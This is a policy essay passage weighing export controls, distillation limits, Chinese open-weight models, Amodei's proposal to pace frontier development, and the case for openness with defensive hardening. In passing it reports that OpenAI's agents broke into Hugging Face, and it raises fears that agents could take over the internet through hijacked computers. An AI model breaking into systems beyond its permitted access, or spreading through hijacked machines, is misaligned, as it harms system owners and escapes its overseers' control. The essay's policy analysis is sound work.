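Suppose a Chinese company will publish a model's weights five months after an American company first builds something similar. If American law makes American developers wait a year before publishing weights, L is still five months. The law lengthens L only if an American developer would otherwise have published a similar model sooner. That makes it important for companies with the best models to keep their weights private at first, which Anthropic and OpenAI already do. Restricting American developers that trail the Chinese would achieve almost nothing.

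Just Security published a similar argument that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded one, which would end open access without doing much about foreign risks or misuse at home. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations also warned the government against broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare. Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing such restrictions, because people who run open-weight models need chips.

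The American government can still try to slow Chinese developers by limiting their supplies. It has restricted exports of the best AI chips to China since 2022, although it approved sales of Nvidia's second-best chip in December 2025, as The News reports. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that good controls raise China's costs and delay its frontier models. But Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that Chinese developers have adapted by making their algorithms more efficient, and that the controls did not stop DeepSeek from developing highly competitive models.

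Both can be right, since DeepSeek might have released better models sooner with more chips. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, produced GLM-5.3 even though it was on the Commerce Department's Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. The controls evidently don't stop the lag from being as short as five months, but it is unknown whether it would have been three months without them. One test is whether the lag shrinks after Chinese companies install large numbers of newly approved chips, or grows after enforcement improves.

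American officials also want to stop distillation. In July 2026 the director of the White House's science and technology office said that Moonshot AI might have run a covert platform to distil American models on a large scale (House Homeland Security Committee, July 2026 update). In October Anthropic reported more distillation attempts and stopped users from editing conversation history, which makes it harder to extract a model's reasoning. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the US government had issued no comprehensive policy on distillation by mid-October.

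These measures may slow general progress more than progress in hacking, because Z.ai and Moonshot improved their models' hacking largely by letting them practise it. Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale in October, too soon for Anthropic's new measures to have affected its training much, so models released in 2027 will be a better test.

Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips and distillation. It argues that these controls could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028, and that China will stay close to the frontier without them. Anthropic would also gain commercially if its Chinese competitors fell further behind.

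Other proposals concern American businesses' use of Chinese models. On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published a report on an investigation, begun in April, that examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, programming and taking inventory.

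The chairmen fear a repeat of what happened with the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about their equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. An AI model could be harder to remove, because companies can modify it, rename it and build it into other products.

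The chairmen recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, finding out where companies use them, and building up American open-weight alternatives. A bill with a similar aim was advancing in Congress in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Trump administration has discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes this as a way to discourage its use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

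These measures could reduce American dependence on Chinese developers and the danger of hidden flaws in their models. They would do almost nothing to limit proliferation, because criminals don't bid for federal contracts or disclose what software they use. In the chairmen's own example, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A ban on Chinese customer-service software would not have prevented that. Promoting American open-weight models could even shorten L by adding developers who might publish first.

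The United States can delay capabilities that its own companies build first, and it may be able to slow foreign developers somewhat. It can't recall weights that a Chinese company has published. Sanctions, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said are "on the table", might persuade some companies to keep their next model private, but only the Chinese government could require them to.

### Pacing the frontier

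In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the development of new capabilities (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would exceed the working threshold for a security crisis.

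His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks already work with government supervisors in a similar way.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
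3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Under pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn much from current models, and he believes an extra year or two of such research could greatly reduce the risk.

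The industry has made the most progress on outside evaluation. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and announced in October that six people from METR had employee-like access. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, although OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. An agreement between companies to slow down faces legal obstacles. The Associated Press reported that on 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors.

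Slowing frontier development would delay new capabilities, but existing ones would keep spreading. If every frontier company stopped training today, developers of open-weight models could still catch up with GPT-6.2 Astra. Criminals could still download GLM-5.3, and employers could still replace clerical work with models they already have.

How much a slowdown helps with capabilities that don't exist yet depends on the developers behind the leaders. Suppose a closed model would gain a new hacking ability in January 2027 and an open-weight model would match it in June. Suppose also that the leading companies agree to a slowdown that delays them by four months.

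| | First closed model | First open-weight model | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pacing | January 2027 | June 2027 | 5 months |
| Leaders slow down, and so do followers | May 2027 | October 2027 | 5 months |
| Leaders slow down, but followers don't | May 2027 | June 2027 | 1 month |

If followers rely on the leaders' published methods and on distillation, a four-month slowdown by the leaders delays the followers too, and institutions get four extra months to prepare. If followers can develop the ability independently, it still becomes public in June, and defenders get only one month with the closed model before then instead of five. In that case, a slowdown of more than five months would let the followers develop the ability first.

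For the same reason, American companies can slow down by only about the length of their lead before others overtake them. In hacking, that lead is a matter of months, so Amodei's extra year or two would probably require either China's agreement or controls that also slow Chinese developers. The Toda Peace Institute, replying to an essay Amodei published in June, argued that a coalition of democracies isn't enough for risks on the scale he describes, and proposed a United Nations process for verifying frontier AI. That process would include China, but it would take time to negotiate, and negotiators would still need a way to detect cheating.

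Toner's distinction between frontier and fixed capabilities explains why pacing is nevertheless more practical than lasting non-proliferation. She thinks chip controls could much more realistically limit how many companies can train frontier models than stop someone with eight chips in a basement. She also excludes the danger of losing control of AI systems from her argument for adaptation, because people have little experience with it. Pacing primarily targets that danger, and it could prevent an accident like the one at Hugging Face even if it did nothing to stop criminals.

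Pacing could also protect the companies that are already ahead. If rivals agree to limit their progress, the leaders face less pressure from one another. A newcomer may also have to pay for evaluators and safety work before it has much revenue. Amodei writes that a coordinated strategy would not sacrifice commercial advantage, which is unlikely to reassure critics worried about entrenchment. The problem would be smaller if a public authority, rather than the companies, set the rules and applied them only to the most capable models.

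The plan would be working if evaluators reported that their findings had led companies to postpone releases, and if METR's time horizons began to double more slowly. A rapid fall in the followers' lag behind the leaders would mean that the followers hadn't slowed down.

### Openness with hardening

People who favour openness doubt that governments can control the spread of models for long. They also value openness because it lets volunteers check their software for flaws, and companies adapt a model to their needs, without asking the developer for approval. Openness also protects countries without a frontier developer from being cut off. Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June, but no government can switch off a model that a hospital in Kenya runs on its own machines.

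But openness may spread power less widely than this suggests. The House committee chairmen point out that Chinese developers are operating at a heavy loss with state support, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Customers can keep the models they have already downloaded, but they depend on a few companies for better ones.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue for investing in defences instead of restricting what AI companies can release. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The June order against Anthropic meets all three criteria. It responded to a possible misuse, shut out millions of ordinary customers, and came from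 the executive branch without a new law or even a published text.

They accept milder measures, such as voluntary tests before release, and regard chip controls as a modest intervention. But they worry about where stronger controls would lead. To keep a capability from spreading, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to capable closed ones, and perhaps the research that scientists can publish. It would face the same problem with every new capability.

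Past cases give some support to the argument against restriction. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of these controls, and encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking. Kapoor and Narayanan also mention fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs until something breaks. For years fuzzers have been better than people at finding some flaws, and anyone can download them, yet they have become mainly a tool for defenders.

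The comparison with fuzzers is imperfect because GLM-5.3 can find a crash, work out whether it is exploitable, and build the exploit. A fuzzer can only find the crash, and a skilled person must do the rest. Encryption is also an imperfect precedent because it mainly protects its users, while an exploit is used to attack someone else.

Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect an easy transition. They note that the first internet worms briefly gave attackers a large advantage, and they consider schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies poorly defended today. They want governments to fund AI-assisted security tests at such places, fund rewards for experts who report flaws, and improve the screening of DNA orders. These measures shorten R no matter which model an attacker uses.

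Publishing weights takes minutes, but replacing a hospital's old equipment takes years, so governments that allow openness without ever paying for the hardening get the shortest L and the longest R. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government has a poor record at this kind of work, which requires Congress, many agencies and thousands of local organisations to cooperate. But they argue that non-proliferation depends on a single barrier. One discovery that makes training much cheaper could break it, and the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared.

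If openness with hardening works, hospitals and water companies should install fixes faster each year, and serious break-ins should stay level or fall as free models improve. The evidence on this from 2026 is mixed.

Governments can restrict some AI capabilities and let others spread. A developer can publish a model that is good at programming, medicine and languages after removing most of its knowledge of dangerous pathogens. Hospitals and small companies would lose very little. Attackers might put the knowledge back, but they would first need the right data and the skill to train the model, which would give vaccine makers more time to prepare.
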